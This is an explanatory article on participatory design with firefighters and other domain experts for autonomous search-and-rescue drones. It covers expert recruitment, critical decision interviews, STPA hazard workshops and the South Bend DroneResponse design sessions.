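# Participatory design with domain experts for safety-critical autonomous systems: methods, benefits and limits

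## What participatory design is and why it is used for safety-critical systems

In participatory design, the future users of a system help decide what gets built, rather than only being observed or consulted by developers. It grew out of Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in the computer systems that employers were introducing. Researchers have since used it in schools, health care and, more recently, emergency work with drones, where a bad design decision can kill someone. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. That possibility changes what users can contribute to the design and how much depends on whether they are right.

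### A river search with one supervisor

Suppose someone has fallen into a river. Firefighters mark a stretch of water on a map, and several drones take off to search it. One firefighter, the drone commander, follows all of them on a screen. Each drone runs its camera images through a computer vision model, software trained to recognise a person in the water. One drone detects a likely victim with confidence above a preset threshold, raises an alert and starts tracking the person. The drone commander looks at the video, confirms the sighting and notifies the incident commander, who directs the operation and sends the rescue boat. The drone commander then checks that the tracking drone has enough battery to stay and orders the others to return.

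*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes this mission for DroneResponse, a system under development with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. The mission is a scenario to design for and goes beyond current practice. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency Incidents* (2022), which covers 114 incidents, notes that a single drone often needs several people to manage it.

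Each drone in the scenario is an autonomous system, a machine that chooses some of its actions without a human command for each. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (2024) classifies these machines by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine needs approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts independently, apart from initial or occasional guidance.

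The river drones mostly fly with a human on the loop, but such labels describe single decisions better than whole missions. In DroneResponse, only drones with a low autonomy level must wait for human confirmation before they start tracking. The commander can also withdraw a drone's permission to start tracking without confirmation during the mission, for instance in weather the vision model was not trained for. People therefore have to design how much a drone may do alone, and the firefighter at the screen has to work within those limits.

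Supervising several machines at once depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined these three levels, and Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues (2020) built their design work with firefighters around them in *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*. In a drone search for a victim, the commander perceives that drone 3 has stopped searching and that its battery is running down. Comprehension is understanding that the drone stopped because it may have found the victim. Projection is working out that the battery will die before the rescue boat arrives, so another drone has to take over now. Even if a screen shows every battery reading correctly, the commander may be unable to work this out in time.

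A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, or people and machines working together, can go wrong. Failures in how people and machines work together are easy to underrate. In an accident that Agrawal and colleagues recount from earlier work, an operator had left the throttle of a hand-held controller fully down before take-off. Software was flying the drone, so the mistake had no effect until the software handed control to the operator. The drone then dropped 30 metres and broke. The accident did not require a malfunction in either the software or the controller.

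Similar problems have contributed to much worse accidents. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy ship *Vincennes* mistook an airliner with 290 people on board for an attacking fighter and shot it down. The co-design paper traces the error partly to an interface that led an operator to confuse the airliner's data with a nearby military plane's. It also cites studies in which design problems contributed to between 60% and 85% of accidents in aviation and with medical devices, many of which investigators had attributed to human error. The range is wide and "contributed to" is a broad category, but even 60% would make design a large part of the safety problem.

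In this field, participatory design involves domain experts, such as firefighters or rescue pilots, who are skilled in the work the system will support but need not know software or AI. River rescuers know, for example, that victims tend to get trapped in "strainers" (obstructions in the current) or tangled in tree roots along the outer bank of a bend. Developers may not learn this from computer vision research. A drone that has this information can fly lower and slower over those places.

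### Who makes the decisions

Participatory design is one of several approaches that bring users and developers together, and people often use the names loosely. The approaches differ in who makes the decisions. In the river example, one such decision is whether a drone may start tracking a suspected victim without human approval.

In usability testing, developers have already answered the question and built their answer into a prototype. They watch firefighters use it, count the errors and choose what to change. In consultation, they ask firefighters for their opinions, perhaps early, but remain free to disregard them. User-centred design goes further, since designers study users' needs at the start and bring users back to assess proposals, but turning those needs into a design remains the designers' job. Greenbaum (1991), in *A Design of Ones Own*, held that the user-centred approach had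 prepared the way for participatory design but was not itself participatory, because participation means taking part in the decisions. In participatory design, firefighters help decide whether the drone may track without being asked. They can also propose an arrangement that no developer had thought of, or object that the question is the wrong one.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, make the same point by distinguishing participation, which is involvement in development work, from influence, which is power to make design decisions. Users can participate a great deal in a project and still have hardly any influence.

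By that standard, much of the work called participatory design involves only limited participation. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, arranged participation on a scale of four levels: consulting people, including them in deliberation, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. They coded 80 research papers on AI projects that reported participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and 8 took their input on the model itself, such as its features or classification threshold. In 74 projects, the project leads picked the participants. Sixty-eight projects gathered preferences or values through methods such as interviews and role-play, and in 57 of these the project team met the participants just once.

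The papers came from many fields, including education, health care and content moderation, so the proportions may not hold for emergency services. But they do show that calling a project participatory design guarantees little about how it was carried out. Qi and Yu examined 185 applications of participatory design from a decade of human-computer interaction conferences and likewise found its core features in some cases but not others.

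Giving users more power is not automatically better. Delgado and colleagues do not treat full user ownership as the right goal for every project, and the reasons are fairly clear for safety-critical systems. A firefighter can say how long a drone needs to hover over a victim, but the engineer has to determine whether the battery allows it and cannot hand over responsibility for that answer.

### Origins in Scandinavian workplaces

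The founding argument for participatory design was that people affected by a decision have a right to share in making it. On this view, workers are owed participation even if it does not improve the product. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to examine new technology from the workers' point of view. From 1971 to 1973 it ran a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard that produced textbooks, training programmes and agreements with employers on technology. Similar projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS, from 1975) and Denmark (DUE, from 1977). Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 called for workers to take part in designing the systems that planned and controlled their work. A Swedish act of the same year obliged employers to negotiate before major changes in production, but as Ehn points out in *Scandinavian Design*, it still left the decision to the employer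 if negotiations failed.

The argument that participation leads to better products became prominent with UTOPIA, a project that Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers began in 1981 to develop computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The typographers found written system descriptions too abstract to work with, so the researchers used mock-ups, including a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer, which let the workers show their skill by acting out the job. Looking back on the project as members, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues write in *Co-operative Design* that it aimed to "give the end users a voice" and so improve the resulting system. A Swedish newspaper tried a pilot version, but the vendor ran out of capital before completing a commercial one, so the product itself provides little evidence for the argument. In *Designing Democracy*, the historian Lundin (2011) nonetheless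 calls UTOPIA seminal for the methods it left behind. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise it for serving skilled graphic workers at the expense of the women who typed in the journalists' text.

Both arguments apply to drones and firefighters. A firefighter who must act on a drone's report, and answer for a victim it overlooked, has a claim to help decide how the drone behaves. Only the argument from better products depends on experiments, because it predicts that systems designed with experts will work better or fail less, which could be wrong. Greenbaum, an advocate of participatory design, acknowledged in 1991 that she knew of no cost studies of actual participatory projects and relied on word of mouth.

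Advocates say participatory design works through mutual learning. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), who want to revive the Scandinavian tradition for AI, describe this as designers learning how people currently work while those people learn what the technology could do. Both groups have much to learn when the machines are autonomous, since few firefighters have seen a drone make its own decisions and few programmers have carried out a river rescue.

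### Verification, validation and the laboratory

Developers write a system's specification as a set of requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do. Verification is checking whether the system was built to its specification, and validation is checking whether the specification itself was right.

A drone can meet its requirements and still fail in a rescue. Most drones fly home by themselves when power runs low, and a developer might make that a requirement, then verify it by draining the battery fifty times and checking that the drone returns each time. Discussions with the US Navy about sailors lost overboard brought up a case where this rule is wrong. If a drone has found the sailor and no other drone or rescue unit is near, it should stay, come down on the water when its power fails and float there as a beacon. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer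 treated this as a situation in which the system should switch off the automatic return. A drone that flew home would meet the original requirement but abandon the sailor. More battery trials would never have exposed the problem, because a return counts as a success in each one.

Laboratory testing, which includes simulation and bench tests of single components, takes place under conditions the developers control, away from the real work setting. This control lets a team cut the radio link a thousand times in a simulator, at no risk to anyone, and measure the result each time. However, someone has to think of cutting the link, and a simulated river contains only the wind, overhanging branches and bystanders that a programmer put there. Random combinations of these can still surprise the developers, but laboratory tests cannot provoke failures that depend on something missing from the set-up.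 An automated test also records as failures only the outcomes that someone has defined as failures.

Even without field tests, domain experts can widen the range of conditions examined by naming cases the developers had not considered. Agrawal and colleagues accept, however, that no set of scenarios can cover everything. They also judged that one problem, a commander losing track of what the drones were doing, was unlikely to appear early in design. They left it for outdoor tests with physical drones, noisy fire engines and people in the water playing victims.

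A field exercise is a rehearsed mission with real equipment and teams in a realistic place, but without a real emergency. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports one such exercise, a field trial of a two-drone system with firefighters. An exercise has higher fidelity than a simulator, meaning that it more closely resembles the real system and its real use. It also includes conditions that nobody had to specify, such as gusts, radio chatter and the habits of a crew that has worked together for years. However, organisers still choose the site and the time, and everyone knows that the victim is not in danger.

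### The claim that needs evidence

The central claim made for participatory design in safety-critical work is therefore that experts in realistic exercises reveal failure modes that laboratory tests miss. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) describe NAMUR, their Danish project on drones for rescue and firefighting. One objective is to study people and drones in mission-oriented exercises to bring out failure modes and other problems "invisible in purely lab-based evaluations". This position paper draws on earlier work with Danish and Spanish emergency services, but it does not compare what exercises and laboratory tests found.

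The argument about validation does not settle the matter either. It explains why a laboratory test may miss a failure, but researchers would need to measure how often a field exercise would catch that failure, and at what cost.

The claim also conflates the realism of the setting with the expertise of the participants. A useful study would test one system in the laboratory and in the field, with experts and novices in each, and list the failures each group found. If novices in the field found the same failures as firefighters, the realistic setting would explain the result. A fire department could skip the field exercise if firefighters found those failures at a table with paper sketches. The laboratory testing would have to be thorough, since almost any field trial will reveal new faults in a drone that nobody has tested properly indoors. Finding failures also doesn't fix them, and giving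 experts a share in design decisions may matter most when the team has to choose which faults to repair.

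## Choosing the experts and studying their work

A participatory project starts with a list of everyone the system affects. For the river search, the list includes the incident commander, the drone commander, the boat crew, the dispatcher who takes the emergency call, the technician who charges and repairs the drones, people watching from the bank and the person in the water. Their knowledge overlaps less than an outsider might expect. The boat crew knows how long a launch takes, which determines how long a drone must keep a victim in view. The dispatcher has heard how vaguely callers describe a place. The technician may be the only one who knows which batteries no longer hold a full charge.

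### Who can speak for each role

The team then decides who can speak for each role. Working responders can mostly speak for themselves, but a department that has never flown drones has no drone commander to ask. Ideally, the team invites both the firefighter likely to get the job, for their knowledge of the river, and a drone pilot from another service. Senior officers often offer to speak for their crews, but an incident commander who last worked in a boat ten years ago may describe the job as it was then.

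A design team can't recruit the people who will need rescuing in the future, but survivors of past rescues, relatives or people acting the part can stand in for them. For the trials in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, researchers recruited 22 volunteers to play bystanders, partly by word of mouth and partly through the fire departments involved. Such volunteers can describe what it is like when a drone approaches them. However, they probably think better of the fire service than a random crowd would, and they know that nobody is in danger. There may be no stand-in for a frightened child or someone who doesn't understand the drone's spoken instructions. The team should record which roles nobody represented, so that it doesn't later mistake a lack of objections for agreement.

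Design teams usually reach working responders through a chief, who can release people from a shift and will often offer to choose them. Chiefs have good reasons to send people who explain things well and reflect well on the department. The firefighter who complains about every new piece of equipment stays at the station, although that person may know best how crews work around its problems. If the chief also sits in on the session, junior staff may not admit that they skip a step in the official procedure. The team therefore loses mostly information about how crews depart from the rules, which it needs because the drone will have to work with what crews actually do.

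Relying on volunteers creates a different gap, because people who give up an evening to talk about drones tend to like them, whereas the finished system's users will also include colleagues who distrust it or would rather not learn it. Compulsory attendance avoids this. In the field trials, all 67 firefighters had to take part, without extra pay. But people under orders may be guarded in what they say, and the researchers could interview only some of the firefighters afterwards because not all were available.

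As a reasonable compromise, the chief can approve the project while the design team draws names from the roster, covering every shift and rank. The team can also ask each crew for its strongest sceptic, meet junior staff without their superiors and record who declined. This makes more work for the department, which has to cover the absences.

### Studying the work before a prototype exists

In a ride-along, a researcher accompanies a crew for whole shifts, watching, taking notes and asking questions in quiet moments. The researcher sees things that responders no longer notice and so would never mention, such as a commander working a touchscreen in wet gloves while messages come in on two radios. The main drawback is the time required, since a crew may go weeks without a river rescue. The department also has to accept an extra person at dangerous scenes, and the researcher has to protect the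 privacy of people in distress. Rare emergencies will probably not happen during the visit, and a commander's reasoning is hard to infer by watching. The researcher also learns little about how a crew would use a machine it doesn't have.

Researchers use the critical decision method to study rare emergencies by interviewing experts about ones that have already happened. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely through interviews with fire commanders. The expert picks a difficult incident they handled themselves and recounts it without interruption. Expert and interviewer then build a timeline and mark the points at which the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, expected and considered. A commander who moved a search downstream might recall, only when asked, that debris was piling up behind one bridge pier. Finally,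 the interviewer asks how things might have gone if, for example, it had been dark or a newcomer had been in charge.

Each interview can take up to two hours, needs a skilled interviewer and produces a long transcript to analyse. It can reveal cues and judgements that are not in any manual. But people remember events as tidier than they were, may prefer to discuss incidents that ended well, and saw the incident from only one position. Radio logs and an interview with someone else who was there can correct some of these problems. The interviews also cover little routine work, where boredom or haste may cause trouble.

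A focus group is a guided discussion among several practitioners. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, used focus groups to ask police in Virginia how they look for missing people and how a fleet of affordable wheeled robots might help. They considered observing searches, but few agencies had such fleets, so there was no robot-assisted search to watch. In focus groups, they could ask officers about hypothetical cases instead.

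The researchers recruited eight officers from five agencies by convenience sampling, choosing people they could reach. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers opened with a short slide presentation, kept modest to avoid overselling the robots, and then asked about the officers' roles, current searches, difficulties and possible uses for robots. When someone mentioned a general problem such as coordination, the researchers asked them to describe a real search step by step. They also asked where the officers would send three robots in a residential area, and what they would need to know first. They made no recordings, to respect confidentiality. Two researchers took notes independently while a third led the discussion, and the three reconciled the notes right after each session.

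The officers plan searches around the kind of person who is missing. They expect children to head for water and people with dementia to hide close by or keep walking along pavements. One officer estimated that about half of missing older adults turn up on or near a pavement. The officers distrust witnesses' descriptions of colour, because people confuse green with blue and purple with red. Plans change constantly as teams report what they have and haven't found, and there are rarely enough people to search every likely place at once. Zhou and colleagues turned these findings into six design requirements. One is that the system should revise routes when new reports arrive and explain each revision. Another is that it should record who approved each change and on what evidence, so that a commander can defend the search later.

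A few hours of discussion produced useful material. Without it, a robotics laboratory could easily have built software that computes one optimal route and trusts a witness who says the jacket was green. The evidence is much stronger on how officers search now than on whether robots would help, since the officers were imagining a fleet they had just seen on slides. The eight participants were four detectives, a sergeant, a lieutenant, a captain and a major. They included no patrol officers, who start each case by filling in the missing-person form. A list of the roles involved in a search would have exposed this gap. Junior members may also hold back in any group with such a spread of ranks.

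A survey can reach more people in more places with less effort per person, because everyone answers the same written questions in their own time. Writing good questions is harder, since the researcher must already know what is worth asking and cannot follow up on a puzzling answer. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about what robots should tell them. "Semantic information" here means what things are and how they relate, for example that an object is a gas tank and is close to a victim. The questionnaire, offered in four languages, combined a standard scale of attitudes to robots with ratings and open questions about the respondents' own missions.

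On average, respondents rated such information 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness in situation awareness and 3.9 for value in predicting unforeseen emergencies. They wanted more ways to receive it. For example, four currently got information through vibration, but eleven would have liked to. On average, they said it had to be 74.6% accurate for them to trust it and 67.8% accurate for them to find it useful. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that responders would accept imperfect help.

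A designer should not copy these percentages into a requirement. They are averages of 20 answers, and a single accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed victims. If 5 of 1,000 river images show a person, software that never reports anyone is right 99.5% of the time but finds no one. The two respondents who gave no figure may have been more helpful. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was, and the other said the accuracy needed depended on the situation.

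The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional contacts, and only three were women. They describe the group as "mostly pro-robots" and suggest that such people may give a new robot the benefit of the doubt. The ratings may therefore overstate how warmly an ordinary crew would receive the technology. Surveying more people recruited in the same way would make the averages more precise but would not remove this bias.

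None of these methods replaces the others, and their order affects how well they work. Researchers learn enough of the vocabulary from a few ride-alongs to run a good interview or focus group, and they can then use what they hear there to choose survey questions.

### A hazard workshop, step by step

Studying the work shows how people do it now. In a hazard workshop, participants work out how the planned system could hurt someone. One widely used procedure is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains for practitioners. Older methods mostly identify parts that could break, while STPA also identifies commands that are unsafe in the circumstances even when every part works, as in the accident with the throttle left down. Because the analysis can begin from a rough concept, a team can run it with firefighters before building anything.

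The participants begin with losses, meaning outcomes they refuse to accept. For the river search, these might be the death of the victim, an injury to a rescuer or bystander, and the loss of a drone. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. This example uses three: nobody is watching a victim the search has already found, a drone comes down among people, or a drone gets too close to another aircraft.

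Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. The incident commander directs the drone commander, who sends commands to the drones through the control software. The drones send back their position, battery charge and video. Firefighters can correct this drawing quickly, for example by pointing out that the boat crew also radios the drone commander directly. The drone commander can send "return to base", but a drone's own software can also trigger it when the battery runs low. The team has to analyse both cases, and the example here follows the commander.

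For each command, the participants ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it or to give it at the wrong time. Leveson and Thomas add a category for commands that last too long or stop too soon, but it covers continuous actions such as braking and doesn't apply to a single instruction like "return to base". Sending that instruction to the wrong drone counts as giving it when it is unsafe. Each entry must state the real circumstances that make the command dangerous. Reversing the entry gives a constraint, which is an early form of requirement.

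| Error | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | The commander recalls the drone tracking a victim before another drone or a rescuer has the victim in view. | Nobody is watching the victim. | The commander must not recall a tracking drone until someone else has the victim in view. |
| Too late | The commander recalls a drone when its battery can no longer get it home against the wind. | The drone comes down among people. | The commander must recall a drone while it can still reach a safe landing place. |
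| Not at all | The commander leaves a drone in the air when a rescue helicopter enters the search area. | The drone gets too close to the helicopter. | The commander must recall drones from the area before the helicopter enters it. |
| Wrong drone | The commander recalls drone 3, which is tracking the victim, when drone 2 has the low battery. | Nobody is watching the victim, and drone 2 may come down among people. | The commander must recall the drone that needs to return and leave the tracking drone in place. |

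The first two constraints can conflict. If the tracking drone is running out of power and no replacement is near, the commander has to break one of them. Letting the drone float as a beacon, as one might for a sailor lost overboard, could fail on a river because the drone would drift away from a victim pinned against a fallen tree. Engineers and rescuers should share the design decision about which constraint to break.

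The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about, or how a correct one could fail to take effect. The commander might recall the wrong drone because two symbols overlap on the map, or because someone shouted "bring three home" and meant three drones. A correct recall command might never reach the drone because the radio link has dropped.

Such explanations can come from observation as well as imagination. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied a version of STPA to a five-day Norwegian military course in which trainees managed up to three drones. One trainee assigned tasks and watched the results while another handled launches, landings and batteries, and they swapped roles. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially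 around a swap, which delayed tasks. Alerts about new detections sometimes came so fast that people missed other cues or reacted late. Trainees were also unsure whether a drone would continue its task. Any of these problems could delay a recall, and the confusion over authority could leave two people each waiting for the other to send it.

According to *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a more formal way of doing this step is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches flaws that nobody knew about, but its extra rules take longer to teach. This is a drawback when the experts are firefighters who have only one evening available.

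For the workshop, Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise and a facilitator who knows the method. They warn that a system's designers can be defensive and may refuse to list an unsafe command because they believe they have already prevented it. Testers are often good participants because they are used to doubting specifications. A drone team could look for the same attitude in a maintenance technician or a safety officer.

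In their example of a first use, in a highly automated factory, an eight-person team took three weeks and about 300 person-hours. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest of the work with individual experts or small groups. A fire department could probably manage that schedule more easily than a week of meetings.

STPA can produce more results than a team has time to analyse. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed electric air taxis in British airspace with the regulator, operators, air traffic services and helicopter pilots. They found 317 unsafe control actions but had time to trace causes for only the 110 most important. Even those led to 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they kept 124 high-priority requirements, of which 56 exposed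 gaps in existing rules or procedures. The outside experts helped set the priorities by scoring each unsafe action on criteria such as how likely it was and how easily someone would notice it. The researchers also linked unsafe actions directly to losses, skipping the hazards, so that experts new to STPA could see the consequences. This shortcut might also suit firefighters.

The evidence on how well STPA finds hazards is more mixed than its developers suggest. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the causes that traditional methods found, and more. But Elizebeth and colleagues cite a comparison on a collision-avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors, while failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail, found more component failures. Drones have plenty of both, so it makes sense to use both methods. These comparisons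 also don't show how much longer or better the list of hazards becomes when firefighters help to write it.

### Bringing in outsiders

Critics object that workshops of this kind consult only insiders. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) argue that safety analysis mostly consults people who already belong to the system, such as designers, managers and operators. The people affected by the system know different things about it. In a river search, for example, the firefighters, the engineers and the chief may all overlook a problem that only the person in the water would experience.

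Their remedy is to invite organisations that already act on behalf of affected people. They tried it on software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two staff members of the municipal ombudsman (an independent office that handles complaints against the city) and two people from civil society organisations. Six attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops, with the municipal employees in one and the outsiders in the other. After a short introduction to STPA, participants received a large printed draft of the control structure, corrected it alone for 40 minutes and then discussed it for another 40.

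Each group added different things to the map. Municipal staff added the political bodies that commission and approve the system. The civil society participants added places to complain outside the city administration, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked who had taken part in the official risk assessments. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

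The researchers then used the maps for a full safety analysis. In one scenario, staff handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices that the software keeps making the same mistake. A drone programme could fail in the same way if it reviewed every missed victim in isolation.

The trial is promising, but it doesn't yet show that outsiders find hazards that insiders would miss. de Troya and colleagues compared their results with what the city's public register of algorithms revealed, and a register entry is easy to improve on. A fairer test would compare them with an analysis by insiders alone. The outsiders also helped only with the map, while the researchers identified the unsafe actions themselves. The study included no benefit claimants, whom the software affects, and no caseworkers, who use it every day. Outside organisations also gain no power over the design just by being invited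 to take part.

For a river search, the equivalent outsiders might be a drowning-prevention charity, a disability organisation or a group of bereaved families. They may need a different format from the one used with engineers. The ombudsman's staff said a system map was far from how they think about people's cases, which probably explains why they added so little to it. Someone from a deaf people's organisation could contribute more by describing what happens when a drone's loudspeaker tells a deaf swimmer to stay where they are.

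## Running design sessions: the South Bend firefighters' drone project

A design session is a meeting in which experts and developers decide together what a system should do, usually with a sketch or prototype in front of them. The best-documented sessions on emergency drones were for DroneResponse, the river-search system from South Bend, Indiana. Agrawal and colleagues held them in 2019 and published their account in January 2020. Fifteen emergency responders and ten researchers took part, and two of the paper's fourteen authors worked for the fire department. The procedure doesn't depend on the project's image-recognition software, which is long out of date.

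### From a shared vision to a working prototype

The project began with three months of meetings before anyone designed a screen. In April and May, the fire chief, the chief of operations and the city's drone coordinator met two researchers to agree on a vision and sketch scenarios. In June, six firefighters and a fire inspector joined a larger brainstorming meeting, where the group picked out the most important uses, including river rescue. In July, six researchers went on ride-alongs with shift supervisors.

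The fire chief selected all the responders for their skill in drone piloting and river rescue. South Bend had plenty of expertise, since it trains about 100 responders a year in swift-water rescue. However, the chief attended two of the three design sessions, which may have made junior staff less candid. The attendance list includes no dispatcher and nobody representing the boat crew.

The researchers wrote up river rescue as a use case, a numbered account of how a task should go and what might interrupt it. The main sequence is the river search described earlier, and branches cover the exceptions. At the first step, the system may lose contact with a drone, and must then show how long the drone has been out of contact. At the fourth step, the commander may ask for more images, and the system sends another drone to the spot. Each route through the use case is a scenario that people can act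 out or watch.

In the first design session, on 12 July, the drone coordinator and one firefighter demonstrated DroneSense, the commercial software their department used to track drones that pilots flew by hand. They pointed out what they liked, what they disliked and what was missing. The researchers then gave them maps, video windows, drones, people and fire engines made of paper to arrange into the screen they wanted. As they arranged the pieces, the two participants discussed what an incident commander and a drone commander would each need to see. They also asked for ways to track people as well as drones and to mark hazards on the map.

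A paper prototype is easy to change. A firefighter can move the video window to the middle of the screen in seconds, and programmers have no reason to resist the change to protect a week's work. But paper can't show a drone stopping its search without being told to while the commander is looking elsewhere, and much of the difficulty in supervising autonomous machines comes from such moments.

The researchers therefore turned the layout into wireframes, which are plain drawings of each screen. They then turned these into an executable prototype, a web application that ran simulated drones through real control software. Firefighters could now watch a mission unfold and react to it. The researchers used the prototype in sessions on 28 August and 2 September.

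### Cards for spotting design errors

Firefighters can say that a screen confuses them without knowing why, or what else might confuse them later. To help them criticise the design more precisely, the researchers taught them some of the vocabulary of situation awareness. Endsley had described eight "demons", common design errors that undermine situation awareness. The researchers made cards for six of them and added three demons from their own experience with drones, listed last in this table.

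| Demon | What goes wrong | Example in a river search |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunnelling | Someone fixes on one source of information and neglects the rest. | Enlarged video from one drone covers the status messages of the others. |
| Misplaced salience | A warning misleads because of its position or appearance. | A low-battery alert appears between two drones and could refer to either. |
| Information overload | The screen presents more than a person can process. | Several videos, crew positions and status messages compete for attention. |
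| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | A supervisor relies on the automation and stops following it. | The commander no longer knows where the drones plan to fly. |
| Errant mental model | Someone has a wrong idea of how the system behaves. | The commander expects software trained on daylight images to work equally well at dusk. |
| Requisite memory trap | The design relies on people remembering too much. | The commander has to recall each drone's battery level and type of camera. |
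| Misaligned interfaces | The screen and the physical controls disagree. | The throttle is fully down while software keeps the drone in the air. |
| Communication failure | People and machines lose contact or misunderstand each other. | An unclear radio order leaves part of the river unsearched. |
| Enigmatic autonomy | People can't tell what the machine may do or why it did something. | A drone changes its route and nobody knows the reason. |

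The researchers left out two of Endsley's demons. They expected stress and fatigue to matter less because the missions were short, and they thought their new system had too few features to be overly complex.

Each card had a picture, a short explanation and, where necessary, a simpler name. For instance, "misplaced salience" became "misplaced warnings". At the start of the August and September sessions, the researchers presented the cards one at a time. For each error, they asked the firefighters to think of a situation in their own work where it would matter and to say whether they had encountered it in DroneSense. These questions probably help more than the explanation does, because a pilot who connects a term to a problem they have had with the current software is more likely to recognise the same error on a new screen.

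The cards also steer attention, because people who have just learned nine kinds of error will look for those nine and may not mention a problem that has no card. A facilitator can reduce this effect by asking for general reactions to the prototype before handing out the cards.

### Choosing scenarios and asking about them

The researchers couldn't act out every route through the use case, so they wrote six rules for choosing scenarios. They looked for:

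- points where a person has to decide something, such as whether to confirm a sighting, reject it or ask for more images
- major changes that a drone makes by itself, such as switching from searching to tracking
- decisions that require the user to predict what will happen next
- situations where the screen and the hand-held controls have to agree
- foreseeable exceptions, such as a lost radio link or a drone that flies away
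- ordinary activity that may go on for a long time, such as following drones across the map

They then created variants with several simultaneous events or different light and visibility. Two of the published scenarios also refer to a seventh and an eighth rule that are not in the published list.

The result was five scenarios, most with variants. In one version of the battery scenario, a drone with low charge comes home while a replacement takes off. In the other, a drone mistakenly returns for a new battery with more than 80% of its charge left. Mixing correct and faulty behaviour is good practice, because the audience has little reason to check the drones in a demonstration if they always do the right thing.

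In each walkthrough, the researchers played a scenario on the prototype and used three questions to start the discussion. One of them, "What is happening?", tests whether people have perceived and understood the situation. The facilitator should ask it before explaining anything, because an explanation gives away the answer. In the scenario with the lost radio link, a timer blinked beside a drone to show how long the drone had been out of contact. The firefighters didn't understand why the timer was blinking. After discussing it, they agreed it was a good signal and said they would remember it.

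A design team should give more weight to the firefighters' initial confusion about the timer than to their later agreement, because they agreed after hearing what it meant. A commander on another shift might see the timer for the first time during a rescue, with nobody there to explain it.

The next question, "What do you want to be able to do?", concerns decisions and what people expect to happen. When a simulated drone found a possible victim, the researchers asked the firefighters how much it should do alone. The firefighters confirmed that it should start tracking without waiting for permission. They were helping to set the limits of the drone's autonomy as well as the layout of the screen, although in this case they endorsed what the researchers had already designed.

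Finally, the researchers asked the firefighters whether they saw any demons at play. They also probed for demons with indirect questions, such as whether rain would change what the firefighters did. Someone who says no may have an errant mental model of how well the cameras work in rain. Indirect questions are harder to prepare, but they test people's understanding without telling them which error to look for.

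### Three alarms at once

A pilot flying a drone by hand mainly has one aircraft to worry about, but in DroneResponse a single commander receives the alarms from all the drones. The researchers therefore ran a walkthrough of a mission in which three alarms sounded together: the system had lost contact with a firefighter's tracking device, one drone had spotted a possible victim, and another had a low battery.

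The firefighters first said they could prioritise the alarms themselves, as experienced responders do constantly. Someone running a survey might have stopped there. But as the firefighters kept talking, they asked for two colours, with bright red for victims so that they would see those alarms first. The researchers built this into the prototype for the next session, five days later.

Nobody measured whether the scheme helped commanders find victims' alarms faster. It ranks alarms by type, but their urgency depends on the situation. A firefighter whose tracker goes silent in fast water may be in as much danger as the victim, and a low battery matters most on the drone that is keeping the victim in view. The system also uses colour to identify each drone, and one drone in another scenario was red. A team that copies the idea should reserve one colour for victims.

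In the red drone scenario, the system reports that the red drone is malfunctioning, and the operator picks up the red hand-held controller to take over. The controller is mislabeled and is paired with the blue drone, so the blue drone starts following the operator's commands while the red one continues to malfunction. The researchers wanted to see whether the screen would help the operator work out what had happened.

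The firefighters proposed permanently coloured controllers, each with a small display showing the drone's status and video. Permanent colours would stop people from attaching the wrong label, but someone could still pair a red controller with a blue drone in the software. The display might reveal that mistake, provided its picture comes from the drone the controller actually commands. Agrawal and colleagues report these suggestions but do not say whether anyone diagnosed the fault from the screen.

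Other walkthroughs led to smaller changes. When a drone with a low battery flew off by itself, a firefighter asked "where is home?" and proposed an icon to mark it. The firefighters also wanted the buttons for confirming or rejecting a sighting placed over the video, where the commander would already be looking. They agreed with the researchers that constantly changing latitude and longitude figures were distracting, but one pointed out that dispatchers might need the coordinates in a flood or a wide-area search, so the researchers made them available on request.

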